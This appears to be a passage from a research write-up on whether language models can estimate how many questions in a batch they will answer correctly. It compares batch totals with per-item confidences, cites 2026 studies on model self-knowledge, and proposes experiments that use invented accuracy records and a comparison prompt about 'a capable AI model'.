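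The result from the question alone is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it looks. Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as either model. That overall rate may still be enough for a batch estimate, because it gives an accurate total for a random batch of such questions even though it can't identify which answers will be wrong.

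Whether models have any special knowledge of themselves remains unsettled. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behavior on other inputs more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer. This is evidence of self-knowledge about the reasons for individual answers, not about success rates. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is closer to the question of batch estimates because it asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to a user who disagreed. Their predictions barely correlated with their actual rates (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". If estimates of correct answers work the same way, a model's estimate for a batch may mostly reflect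 its beliefs about AI models in general.

Under this explanation, a model's total comes from a general expectation about the type of test, while its item confidences come from the questions. The total should be nearly the same whether or not the model has answered, and it should vary little between easy and hard batches of the same type. The gap should be positive when the general expectation is lower than the averaged confidence and negative when it is higher. Llama-3.2-90B's tendency to estimate eight right answers out of ten fits this explanation. However, all seven models gave lower counts when Xu and colleagues stopped requesting answers, so a general expectation can't be the only source of those totals.

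An easy way to test this explanation is to give the model an invented record, telling it before some batches that it got 45% of similar questions right and before others that it got 90% right. If the record explains the gap, the total should move toward the stated figure much more than the item confidences do. If the total doesn't move, or if both estimates move equally, the explanation fails. Qwen3-32B's item confidences improved after it was given five past results, which suggests that both might move. A second prompt could ask how many of the ten questions "a capable AI model" would get right. If the answer matched the model's estimate for itself across many batches, even where its own accuracy was unusual, the model would be using a general belief about AI models rather than its own record.
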